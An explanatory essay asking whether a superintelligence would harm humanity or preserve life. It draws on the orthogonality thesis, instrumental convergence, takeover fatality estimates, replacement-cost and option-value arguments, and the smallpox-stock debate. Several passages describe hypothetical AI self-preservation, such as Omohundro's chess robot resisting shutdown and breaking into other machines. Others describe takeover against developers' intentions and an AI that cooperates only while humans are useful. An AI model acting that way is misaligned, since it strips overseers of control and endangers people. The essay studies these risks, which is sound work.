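# Would a Superintelligence Be Hostile to Humans or Value Preserving Life?

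## The question and the terms it turns on

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and invention. No such agent exists yet, and people disagree about how one would treat humanity. Some hold that an intelligent agent does not destroy life without a reason, since life took billions of years to arise and would be hard to recreate. Others answer that an agent with no ill will toward people could still wipe them out as a side effect of doing something else, if it were indifferent to them or careless about them.

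Put like that, both claims could be true. A company that drains a marsh to build a car park has a reason to drain it, but no reason to want the frogs dead. So "not without a reason" might mean that the agent won't kill for nothing, which hardly anyone in the debate would deny. Or it might mean that the agent won't kill unless it has something against its victims, but the company is a counterexample, since it kills the frogs without having anything against them. The open question is whether a superintelligence would value life more than whatever else it could do with the space, matter and energy that life takes up.

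### Hatred, carelessness and concern

People often use "hostile" for several attitudes that need separate names. Malice, or hostility proper, means wanting to harm humans for its own sake, as a bully torments a classmate for pleasure. Indifference means giving human life no weight, for or against. Most drivers, for example, have nothing against the insects they hit but wouldn't take a slower road to save them.

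A negligent agent gives human life some weight but doesn't take enough care to protect it, like an owner who is fond of a dog but leaves it in a hot car. An agent with slight concern has a very small but real preference that humans survive. Many people have this level of concern for a spider, and will carry it out to the garden if a glass is within reach but would not miss a train to do it. An agent with full concern has human survival and welfare among its main aims, just as a parent who gives up a job to nurse a sick child has the child's recovery as a main aim.

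Evidence against one of these attitudes may not count against the others. For example, a proof that no superintelligence would ever hate people would rule out the case of the bully, but not those of the insects and the dog.

A superintelligence could let people die through negligence, even if it plans better than everyone else. Ryan Greenblatt describes how this could happen in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. (A takeover here means AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions.) Human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. An AI system might likewise have a slight wish to keep people alive, know that it has it, and never act on it. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, partly because a system running a huge industrial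 expansion might be better placed than a human firm to look after small priorities.

### Final goals and the means to them

An agent places final value on what it wants for its own sake, and instrumental value on what it wants only as a way to get something else. Most passengers value a train ticket instrumentally and would do without it if they could arrive some other way, but someone who collects old tickets may value the same ticket finally. The distinction matters for preserving life because an agent could value people in either way. It might care about them as friends do, or it might want their labour, knowledge or trade, in which case its reason to keep them would last only as long as they were useful.

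The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Most later writers discuss the version given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) presents intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. There are some exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "Intelligence" is used narrowly here to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on one beach. The thesis concerns what is possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely or that a superintelligence would be indifferent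 to people, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they had in mind. If it is true, we cannot infer that an agent will care about people just because it is very intelligent. Philosophers still argue over whether greater intelligence might at least tend to make an agent kinder.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the pioneering case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning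 that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom named the idea the "instrumental convergence thesis" and worded it more cautiously, arguing that some means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. More computing power would make it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. A robot intelligent enough to see what chess requires would have both reasons without anyone giving it a separate goal of surviving or breaking into machines.

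Even an agent with a modest goal could find uses for more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as it had no better use for those resources. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from the rest of the cosmos for defences and for computers to plan with. But Bostrom says expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to expand easily, or for one that faces rivals of similar power, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such rivals would change the argument.

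*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in terms of how developers train AI. It argues that even innocuous-seeming goals can lead AI agents towards self-preservation and power-seeking. It also explains how an agent could end up with a goal that nobody wanted. Developers may specify the goal badly, or the system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but leads to unintended behaviour after release.

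Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," adding that people consist of atoms that it "can use for something else" (Yudkowsky 2008, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*). He was discussing a thought experiment in which an AI can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He argued that this would kill everyone unless the AI considered the effects on living things when choosing how to rearrange the matter. In his view, an AI that doesn't hate people could still kill them, because their existence prevents the matter from being used in other ways.

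It does not mean that every AI must be like this; the same chapter discusses a "Friendly" AI that would use the same powers to cure diseases. The mention of atoms is best not taken too literally. All human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so they would supply very little material. But an agent could kill people without wanting their atoms, because industry on a large enough scale could boil the oceans or capture the sunlight.

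### Weighing life against the cost of sparing it

The economist Bryan Caplan once replied point by point to a later version of Yudkowsky's argument. In the wording that Caplan (2016) quotes, leaving a person alive represents an opportunity cost to the AI: whatever it could have made from the same materials. (Caplan agreed, for what it's worth, that AIs are not "automatically nice".) That way of putting it suggests a simple comparison. Call the final value that an agent places on life *F*, the instrumental value *I*, and the sparing cost *C*, which is the share of its resources that the agent gives up by leaving humans or the Earth alive. With all of them in the same units, the agent spares life when

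*F* + *I* > *C*.

*F* is negative for a hostile agent, zero for an indifferent one, slightly positive for one with slight concern, and large and positive for one with full concern. Negligence doesn't correspond to a particular value of *F*, because a negligent agent may have every reason to spare life under this formula and still fail to do the calculation, get it wrong, or not act on the result.

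The argument that life is costly to create belongs under *I*. The relevant cost is replacement cost, which is what it would take to produce life again, not what it took the first time. Evolution's billions of years matter to the agent only to the extent that it would have to go through something comparable to get life back. Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open because a use for the thing may turn up later, also goes under *I*, as do labour, trade and knowledge. But *I* can also be negative. Bostrom remarks that human beings might be a threat to such an agent, and are certainly physical resources.

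Suppose an agent can command a trillion units of resources, and leaving humanity alive would use one of them. If *F* and *I* are both zero, the agent doesn't spare people, because doing so would leave it with 999,999,999,999 units instead of the full trillion. The result is the same if sparing them uses only a thousandth of a unit, because the agent still gets nothing in return. Now suppose the agent has a slight concern for people, worth two units to it, and sparing them again uses one unit. Sparing them is then worth 999,999,999,999 + 2 units, one more than the alternative, so humanity lives. The fact that sparing people would use few resources therefore gives the agent no reason to do it, but it means that even a slight concern for them can be enough.

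Instrumental value can also lead an agent to spare people, but that value can disappear. An agent with no concern for people would spare them if *I* were five because humans knew something it wanted to learn. Once it had learned this, *I* would fall to zero and the one unit would determine its choice. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying them, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

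The comparison assumes an agent that can always use a little more of a resource. An agent with no use for more would lose nothing by leaving people alone, so its indifference might be harmless. Greenblatt doubts that this would help much. People could still die from the agent's other activities, and if several AI systems shared power, those that wanted rapid industrial growth would pursue it unless the others coordinated with them or fought them. The comparison also depends on how the agent measures what it gives up. A billionth of the reachable universe is a trivial share, but it may be a whole galaxy. Slight concern for people could outweigh the loss if the agent measures it as a share, but fall far short if it measures the absolute amount.

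### Who stands where

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence to place no value on preserving life, or to have values too unlike human ones to keep people alive. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The two evidently hear the opposite hope a lot, since *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, lists among the questions the chapter answers why an AI in such a big universe wouldn't just leave humanity alone, and whether people would still be useful to it as trading partners.

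Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped create the technique of training AI on human feedback, disagreed with Soares in exchanges in 2023. He argued that minds with messy preferences could quite plausibly include a little kindness towards weaker creatures, as human minds do, and that a little might be enough for an AI to spare humans. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he still sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the warning that "Most people could die".

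According to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Christiano told a Toronto audience in November that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. A takeover would be an accident from the developers' point of view even if the AI had planned every step, so the word "accident" leaves open what the AI would want to do with the people it had displaced.

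In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that if an AI takes over, about half of all people die in expectation and literal extinction is about 25% likely, while warning that these numbers are guesses. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at 15% from industrial expansion that the AI doesn't care enough to restrain, and at about 4% from an active wish to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. Most of the remaining risk comes from killing to win or keep power, which doesn't require hatred either. If these guesses are roughly right, hostility in the strict sense is a minor part of the danger.

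Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber both see curiosity as a reason a superintelligence might value life. Musk has argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. His argument depends on people remaining worth studying. Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life while they still have things to learn from it, and later to be interested mostly in one another.

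These people all agree that human extinction would be bad, and that agreement seems to hold more widely. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and 209 of those chains ended in a conclusion about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about that risk differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed on the current state of the technology. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but evidence could shift a dispute about causes and forecasts.

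For any agent, the evidence has to bear on three questions: what the agent would gain from life, what it would give up by sparing it, and whether it would keep living humans or only a record of them. People tend to forget the third. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very small wish to preserve humanity might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on a computer, which could take even fewer resources. Greenblatt counts such copying as death if the person would object to it on reflection. An agent that valued humans only for the information in them might see no reason to ask whether they would object.

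## The argument that life is too costly to replace

An agent that cared nothing for living things could still keep them if they contained something it might need and couldn't easily make again. The idea that a superintelligence would not destroy life without a reason rests on this reasoning. The argument doesn't assume the agent has goodwill, so if it works, it applies to indifferent agents as well as kind ones.

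### Where the argument comes from

In Armstrong's (2013) short story *Mahatma Armstrong*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, an AI helps a man become more altruistic. He extends his concern to more and more things, including rocks, until he decides to destroy all life because living things destroy other things. A commenter objected that this conclusion didn't follow, because genes hold an enormous amount of information that would take billions of years to evolve again. The commenter argued that it would make more sense to confine life to the planet where it began instead.

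The man in the story already cares about everything, and the commenter was disputing how someone like that should trade one thing off against another. The commenter also called evolution valuable in itself. An agent that wants only paperclips values nothing else in itself, including evolution, so the argument works only if the information is useful to that agent.

Another LessWrong user tried to show that every superintelligence would have a use for life, because intelligence is a form of compression. A mind learns by finding patterns in raw data and storing the patterns, which take up less room than the data. Better patterns mean more accurate beliefs, which help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would want to keep learning no matter what its final goal was. But the user argues that it couldn't learn anything new from its own simulations, because a simulation only unpacks patterns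 that the agent already has. It would need complexity from outside, and most of the universe has little to offer. Life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source, which the user compares to the silver mine at Potosí.

The essay's example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It might one day meet a rival that wants screwdrivers instead, and some pattern in human affairs might help it win. So once its survival was secure, it would do best to expand into space, leave the Earth and its surroundings alone, and watch people without interfering, since interference would spoil the data.

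Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) gives a future AI around 40 reasons why killing humanity would be against its interests, even if it wanted only paperclips. Many depend on remote possibilities, such as the AI being inside a simulation, but some do not. Turchin argues that an AI that keeps learning will change its mind about what is useful, so it should put off anything irreversible at least until it has finished improving itself and has explored the universe. He adds that each person holds unique information, which might take few resources to preserve but be almost impossible to reconstruct. *epistle to the successor*, a reworking of a 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence, extends the point about irreversibility to the biosphere. The superintelligence might be able to restore the biosphere after destroying it, but that would probably take a lot of resources, perhaps more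 than leaving it alone.

### Testing the premises

Put together, the argument looks something like this:

1. Living things contain information that took billions of years to accumulate.
2. If a superintelligence destroyed them, it would find that information extremely costly to get back.
3. The information is likely enough to be useful to the agent, whatever the agent wants.
4. The agent can keep the information only by keeping the living things.
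5. Keeping them is worth more to the agent than anything else it could do with the same resources.
6. So a superintelligence would not destroy life.

Nobody in the debate disputes that life took billions of years to evolve, but the agent would care about how hard life is to replace, and replacing something can be far easier than producing it was. A monk might have spent a year copying out a book that a printer can now reproduce in minutes. The time something took to make also doesn't tell us how useful it is. Hardly anyone would pay for a pebble, even though it may have taken a million years to get its shape.

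Evolution was slow partly because it works by blind trial and error. An agent that could read genes or design organisms directly wouldn't have to repeat that process. Premise 2 is most plausible for an agent that destroys life without copying anything first. A negligent agent might well do this, and the loss would be real, but a careful agent would make the copy. Biologists can already read a genome in a tiny fraction of the time it took to evolve.

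How useful the information in living things would be depends on an agent's goals. A frog's genome is very useful for making a frog, but an agent that wants paperclips might find only a handy trick of chemistry in it, or nothing at all. The compression argument is meant to show that the information would be useful to any agent, since learning helps with almost every goal, but it equates complexity with usefulness. Radio static is about as complex as a signal can be, in the sense that no description of it is much shorter than the recording, yet there is almost nothing to learn from it.

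The claim that simulations teach nothing new also looks wrong. The essay's example of a sterile simulation is a chess program playing against itself. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned entirely by playing itself and beat one of the strongest chess engines in the world. The rules settle everything about the game in principle, but playing well requires working out what follows from them. The claim is more plausible for facts that the rules don't settle. AlphaZero could never have learned what people eat by playing chess against itself. An agent could learn some facts about life on Earth only by observing it, though it would still need a reason to want them.

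Even if life is worth studying, an agent would probably learn more from its first look than from its thousandth. Genetics gives a rough idea of how quickly the gains shrink. By a standard formula in population genetics, a random group of *N* people carries on average a share 1 − 1/(2*N*) of the genetic variety in the population they came from, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ. Fifty people would carry 99% of it, and 5,000 people 99.99%. These groups would lack many rare variants that a geneticist might want, but an agent interested in humans only for their genes would have much less reason to keep the other eight billion.

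Culture and behaviour might take longer to exhaust. Turchin suggests that a superintelligence would want to simulate human history to estimate what kinds of alien AI it might meet in space. This is one of the better candidates for a lasting use, because a mistake about a powerful rival could be fatal. But each further century of observation would probably improve the estimate by less, and the superintelligence could also learn about possible AIs by studying or building other AIs.

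The phrase "without a reason" weakens the argument at premise 5. An agent with a better use for the resources has a reason, just as the company that drained the marsh did. So the argument must show that life is worth more to the agent than the alternatives, not just that it has some value.

Turchin does try to make this comparison. He calculates the utility of preserving humanity as the value of humans' instrumental uses minus the risks they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat, and says that the total must stay above zero at every moment of the AI's existence. By his estimate the atoms are worth very little, and he thinks it "safe to say" that humans are worth 1% of all the resources available to the AI. The comparison depends mostly on that 1% figure, which he doesn't derive from anything. Elsewhere he says that the comparison is between two very small quantities, which seems closer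 to the truth but doesn't establish which one is larger.

### When a record would be enough

The remaining claim is that the agent can keep the information only by keeping the living things. Let *p* be the chance that life turns out to be useful to the agent, and *V* what it would be worth in that case. The agent gives up *K* to keep life going, including whatever else it could have done with the resources. It gives up *C* to keep a record instead, which captures a share *s* of *V*. (*C* stood for the sparing cost earlier, but here it applies only to the record.)

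Living things are then worth *pV* − *K* to the agent, and a record is worth *spV* − *C*. So the agent keeps living things only if

(1 − *s*)*pV* > *K* − *C*.

The left side is the expected value of whatever the record misses, and the right side is the extra cost of keeping the original. If even a record isn't worth making, the test is whether *pV* exceeds *K*.

Suppose life has a 1% chance of proving useful and would then be worth a million units. Keeping it alive takes 100 units, while making a record takes one unit and captures 90% of the value. The expected value of keeping life is 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 units, and that of keeping only a record is 9,000 − 1 = 8,999, so the agent keeps living things alive. The table starts with this case and then varies the other numbers, keeping *V* at a million and *C* at one.

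| Chance life is useful (*p*) | Share the record captures (*s*) | Cost of keeping life (*K*) | Value the record misses | Extra cost of living things | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 99 | Living things |
| 1% | 99.9% | 100 | 10 | 99 | A record |
| 0.01% | 90% | 100 | 10 | 99 | A record |
| 1% | 90% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,999 | A record |
| 1% | 40% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 4,999 | Living things |

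These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but the formula shows that a huge *V* helps the argument only in proportion to what the record misses. Defenders of the argument tend to stress how valuable the information in life is, in other words, that *V* is huge. But if the record were perfect, *s* would be 1 and the left side would be zero however large *V* was. The agent would then keep living things only if that took fewer resources than making the record.

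The resources needed to bring life back matter less than they seem to, for a similar reason. *epistle to the successor* compares the resources needed to preserve life with those needed to eliminate and later resurrect it. But the agent would resurrect life only if it turned out to want life back. Suppose keeping life alive takes 100 units of resources, a complete record takes one, and rebuilding life from that record would take 5,000. With a 1% chance of needing to rebuild, the agent would use an expected 50 units on rebuilding plus one on the record, about half of what keeping life alive would take.

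Tom Dekan's *AI Needs Us?* makes the most determined case for a low *s*, by questioning how good a record could be. Dekan argues that a model of humanity is like a map, and the only complete map of a territory is the territory itself. Some systems can't be described more briefly than by reproducing them, and the only way to find out what some processes will do is to let them run. Human society may have both properties. Dekan also draws on a calculation about billiards, in which small errors grow with every collision. Predicting the ninth collision would require allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require allowing for every elementary particle in the universe.

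This is a good argument that no superintelligence could predict humanity in every detail, but it's less clear why the agent would need to. A player can be very good at billiards without predicting the 56th collision. Dekan anticipates this objection and replies that a coarse model would miss rare events, such as a small human innovation that disrupts the whole economy. Such events would matter to an agent whose plans depended on the human economy, but if the agent had replaced that economy, they would matter only if it could learn something from them to use elsewhere.

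A commenter on Dekan's essay pointed out that the argument would prove too much. The only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so an agent that wanted to know as much as possible would also have to build ever larger computers, perhaps out of human atoms. Dekan answered that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects, and people are more complex than pi. But this answer assumes that the agent prefers some subjects to others, which comes close to giving it curiosity as a final goal. Another objection was that an agent would need real humans only to calibrate its simulations, and could dispense with the humans once the simulations were accurate. Dekan doubted that an AI could ever calibrate the simulations successfully, and thought it would keep people so that it could observe them. The disagreement is about how accurate the simulations must be, which depends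 on what the agent wants them for.

The resources needed to preserve humans are easier to estimate, at least roughly, than the value of preserving them. Turchin estimates that a space station housing all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, less than a hundred-billionth of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system. A station for a small group would weigh several thousand tonnes or less, and a store of information about humans a few milligrams. Keeping the Earth would tie up far more matter, about six billion trillion tonnes. Turchin still recommends it, partly because such an unusual planet may be informative and partly because its gravity makes it hard to mine. But he accepts that an AI in a hurry to surround the sun with solar collectors would take the Earth apart.

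"Sparing life" could therefore mean anything from a few milligrams to a planet. The formula also applies to the choices in between. If a small living group provides most of what the agent wants from humanity, then *s* is the share that the group provides and *C* is the resources its space station requires. The value that everyone else adds must then justify the extra resources needed to spare them.

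Turchin's own advice would have an AI keep less than living people. If an AI must kill humanity, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them, so that it can bring people back later if it finds a use for them. He also imagines an AI that "borrows" human atoms by uploading everyone's minds and recreating the Earth when resources are cheaper. This is sensible as a last request, but it implies that a record can stand in for living people, and the argument from replacement cost works only if a record can't.

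Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar outcome in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book. An AI that cared about its history might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital file recording how people's atoms were arranged. They don't count this as survival, and most people presumably wouldn't either.

A population that is kept alive might still live badly. Turchin lists sorting garbage and working in factories among the possible uses for people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such arrangements to factory farming, in which people who wanted cheap eggs kept chickens in miserable conditions and bred them to lay faster than their ancestors did. The complexity essay's answer is that captivity would contaminate the data. That's a fair reply if the agent wants to observe natural behaviour. Such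 an agent would leave people free, but it would have no reason to stop wars and epidemics, because they are part of what it wants to observe.

### Irreversibility and reasons to wait

The best defence of the argument is that the agent can delay its decision, rather than making it once and for all as assumed so far. It can spare life now and still destroy it later, but it may not be able to undo the destruction. A superintelligence would also know least at the start about what was useful to it, because most of its learning would still be ahead.

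*Unpicking Extinction* recommends the same caution to people who are relaxed about the end of humanity. It says they should delay extinction because it is irreversible and delay keeps options open. People may care about humanity for its own sake, so delay could also let them discover that its survival matters more than they had thought. An indifferent agent would have only an instrumental reason to delay, which is that humanity might later prove useful to its goals.

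That part can still be enough to change the agent's decision. In the row of the table where keeping life takes 5,000 units and has a 1% chance of being useful, the agent prefers a record that captures 90% of the value. Now suppose the agent could keep life going for 50 units until it found out whether life was useful, and spend the other 4,950 only if it was. It would spend 50 units for certain, with a 1% chance of spending 4,950 more and gaining a million. Waiting would be worth about 9,900 units on average, against 8,999 for the record, so option value would lead the agent to wait even though it cared no more about life than before.

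This works only if little is lost by waiting. With these numbers, the record is again the better choice if finding out means giving up more than about 960 units. Delay may also be partly irreversible, since an agent can never recover the solar energy it leaves uncollected.

The agent may be most uncertain at the same time that waiting is most dangerous to it, because people could still switch it off and rival AIs could overtake it. Turchin concedes this. He considers such an agent, which he calls a "Young AI", the most dangerous kind, both because it has enemies and because human bodies are worth more to it as a ready source of carbon before it has access to the rest of the solar system. He replies that a Young AI would still need people to keep the electricity on, and by the time it could manage without them, it might be too well protected for them to threaten it. Killing everyone would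 therefore be premature at first and unnecessary later. He thinks any interval when the AI no longer needed people but they could still threaten it would be very short and probably wouldn't exist, but if it did exist, an agent might not need long to act.

Option value also lasts only while the agent expects to learn something that could change its mind. If an older agent had studied life thoroughly and found no use for it, it would have no more reason to wait. It might also find a use for life but then meet that need in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of cattle. Farmers keep cows because there is no cheaper way to make beef, but raising them takes a lot of land, and several startups are trying to make beef without them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if humanity were better at rearranging atoms, there would be far fewer cows.

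A superintelligence that wanted something from living things might likewise design a simpler organism, or a machine, to supply it. Life would be safe from replacement for as long as the agent couldn't build an adequate substitute, or thought it might yet find a use for life that no substitute could serve. Turchin proposes waiting until the AI has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. If that takes billions of years, people would have that long. But by then the AI would be best able to make substitutes and would have the least left to learn from living things.

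## Smallpox stocks, gene banks and the cost of rebuilding life

Governments have spent forty years deciding whether to destroy the variola virus, which causes smallpox, for good. The virus killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but variola's genes evolved over a long time, so the argument from replacement cost still applies. The last natural infection came in 1977, after a ten-year campaign that cost about $313 million (United Nations press release, 1996, *Destruction of Smallpox Virus by 1999 Recommended by Executive Board*). In 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. The only known stocks of live virus are now in freezers at two government laboratories, in Atlanta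 and at Koltsovo in Siberia.

Few life forms have given people a better reason to destroy them. A WHO committee recommended doing so in 1986, and the decisions since then have gone like this:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee recommends destroying the stocks by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee proposes June 1995 instead, but WHO's Executive Board puts off considering it |
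| 1996 | The Assembly sets a date of June 1999, subject to another vote |
| 1999 | The Assembly lets the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly lets research continue until it has met its goals, with no deadline |
| 2011 | The Assembly again favours eventual destruction, but postpones the question for three years |
| 2016 | The Assembly asks for a new review of the research and plans to discuss destruction in 2019 |
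| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

### Why the virus is still there

Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) calls the two sides of the debate over destroying the remaining virus retentionists and destructionists. Retentionists want to keep live virus for research on vaccines, drugs and tests, in case smallpox returns from forgotten samples or a weapons programme. Destructionists worry that the research could itself cause an outbreak. Smallpox laboratories had three accidents after the mid-1970s, one of them fatal, and most people born since 1980 have never had the vaccine. Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, was a destructionist. The Independent quoted him as saying, "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it."

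Some retentionists also wanted to keep the virus for what scientists might learn from it. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argued that variola alters the human immune response in ways that scientists were only beginning to understand, and that further study might require the intact virus.

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) records that the organization's expert committee had already split over this kind of argument. Five of its nine members favoured destroying the virus by that June, two favoured destroying it eventually, with a review in five years, and two wanted to keep it. Those two argued that nobody should rule out scientific discoveries that might become possible later, which is almost purely an argument from option value. The other members agreed that such discoveries could be useful but were more worried about the virus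 escaping. All nine agreed that both laboratories should go on storing cloned DNA from the virus, which would preserve a record of it.

The debate over whether to destroy the remaining smallpox stocks changed once scientists could synthesise related viruses. Those who wanted to keep the stocks took this as a reason for more research, while those who wanted to destroy them took it as a reason to outlaw all possession of the smallpox virus.

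Expert opinion on whether research still needs live smallpox virus has shifted since 2010, when a group of independent experts saw no remaining need for it except to satisfy drug regulators. By 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that work on new antiviral drugs still needed live virus but that new vaccine research did not, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). During the later worldwide outbreak of mpox, a related disease, some patients developed infections resistant to the main smallpox drug. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2024) reports that the committee called access to live virus essential in late 2023. The Assembly endorsed this position a few months later, and WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* still gives it as the current one.

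WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list a visit to the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and one to the American laboratory that ended on 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) found nothing at the American laboratory that needed immediate correction. The United States had already completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. A U.S. Senate letter warned that leaving would raise safety risks because WHO sets the standards for both laboratories.

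This gives some support to the idea that intelligent agents hesitate before an irreversible loss, since each postponement kept both options open. But when WHO asked its 191 member states in 1998, 74 of the 79 that replied favoured destruction and one opposed it. The virus survived largely because the two countries that held it wanted to keep it. In 2011 they led the campaign for retention, while Iran headed the group that wanted destruction, according to a news summary by the health policy organisation KFF. One of the main American fears was that somebody else might have the virus too, and a superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't have that reason to keep a sample of anything.

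They also kept very little. WHO's member states voted unanimously in 1959 to try to eradicate smallpox, and neither side in the debate over the remaining stocks wants the virus outside a laboratory. In 2014, when six forgotten vials of live virus turned up in Maryland, scientists sequenced them, found a previously unknown strain, and destroyed the vials in front of witnesses. If a superintelligence treated humanity this way, people would survive only as a few frozen samples or a computer file.

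### How much there is to copy

Whether a file would be enough depends partly on how much information life contains. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, multiplied the number of cells in each major group of organisms by that group's average genome size. They estimated a total of 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, the paired "letters" of DNA, give or take about two thirds. This DNA would weigh about 50 billion tonnes. Storing the sequence would take 10²¹ computers, each with the average capacity of the four most powerful supercomputers of the time.

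The estimate treats every base pair as a unique piece of information, so it counts one person's genome trillions of times, once for nearly every cell that has a nucleus. The resulting total makes life look impossible to copy. Landenmark and colleagues defend this method on the grounds that even genetically identical organisms interact with their surroundings differently, and that most species die out if their numbers fall too low. These are good reasons to want more than one frog, but they don't show that the second frog's DNA contains any information the first one's doesn't. An agent that wanted only the sequence could store it once.

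The Earth BioGenome Project aims to do roughly that for every named eukaryote, the group that includes animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms. Blaxter, Lewin and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth BioGenome Project Phase II*, expect the next 150,000 genomes to total a little over 200 trillion base pairs, or about 1.3 billion each. At that average, all 1.67 million named species would total about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ base pairs. Each base pair takes two bits to store, so the whole set would fill about 560 terabytes, or some twenty large hard drives. Bacteria, unnamed species and the variation within each species would add a lot, but even a million times this total would be a minute fraction of the biosphere's DNA.

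Hardly any of this record exists yet. By September 2024 the project's members had produced 1,667 genomes that met its standards, and other researchers had produced another 1,798. Together these genomes cover about 0.2% of named species. At the project's 2023 pace of around 50 genomes a month, sequencing the rest would take almost 2,800 years.

Blaxter and colleagues say money is the main obstacle to the Earth BioGenome Project. Each genome has cost $28,000 on average so far, and at that rate all 1.67 million species would cost about $47 billion. The project's budget is $3.9 billion, or about $2,300 per species, which assumes that the cost will fall by more than 90%. That may be optimistic, because finding the organisms won't get cheaper as fast as sequencing them. Many species have been seen only once, and at least ten million more eukaryotes are probably unnamed, so collectors can't set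 out to find them.

An agent that destroyed life today and relied on existing records would lose almost everything, but it might lose far less if it first waited a few decades or did the sequencing itself.

### From a sample back to an organism

Seed banks and frozen collections store whole seeds and cells, not just their genetic sequences. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, has over 1.3 million seed samples, mostly from crops. Kew's Millennium Seed Bank in England has about 2.5 billion seeds from some 40,000 wild species, and the Frozen Zoo in San Diego has cells from more than 11,000 animals. These collections can work as backups. When the war in Syria cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard and grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco.

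A seed, though, is a dormant plant that needs only soil, water and light to grow. Some plants can't be banked this way because their seeds, such as acorns and cocoa seeds, die if they dry out. Recreating an animal from frozen cells is harder. In 2003 scientists cloned the last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the clone died within minutes of birth because its lungs were malformed. In 2020 another team cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, and that clone survived. Both clones had to be carried by a female of a closely related kind, so an agent that had destroyed all the goats and ferrets would have to build an artificial womb.

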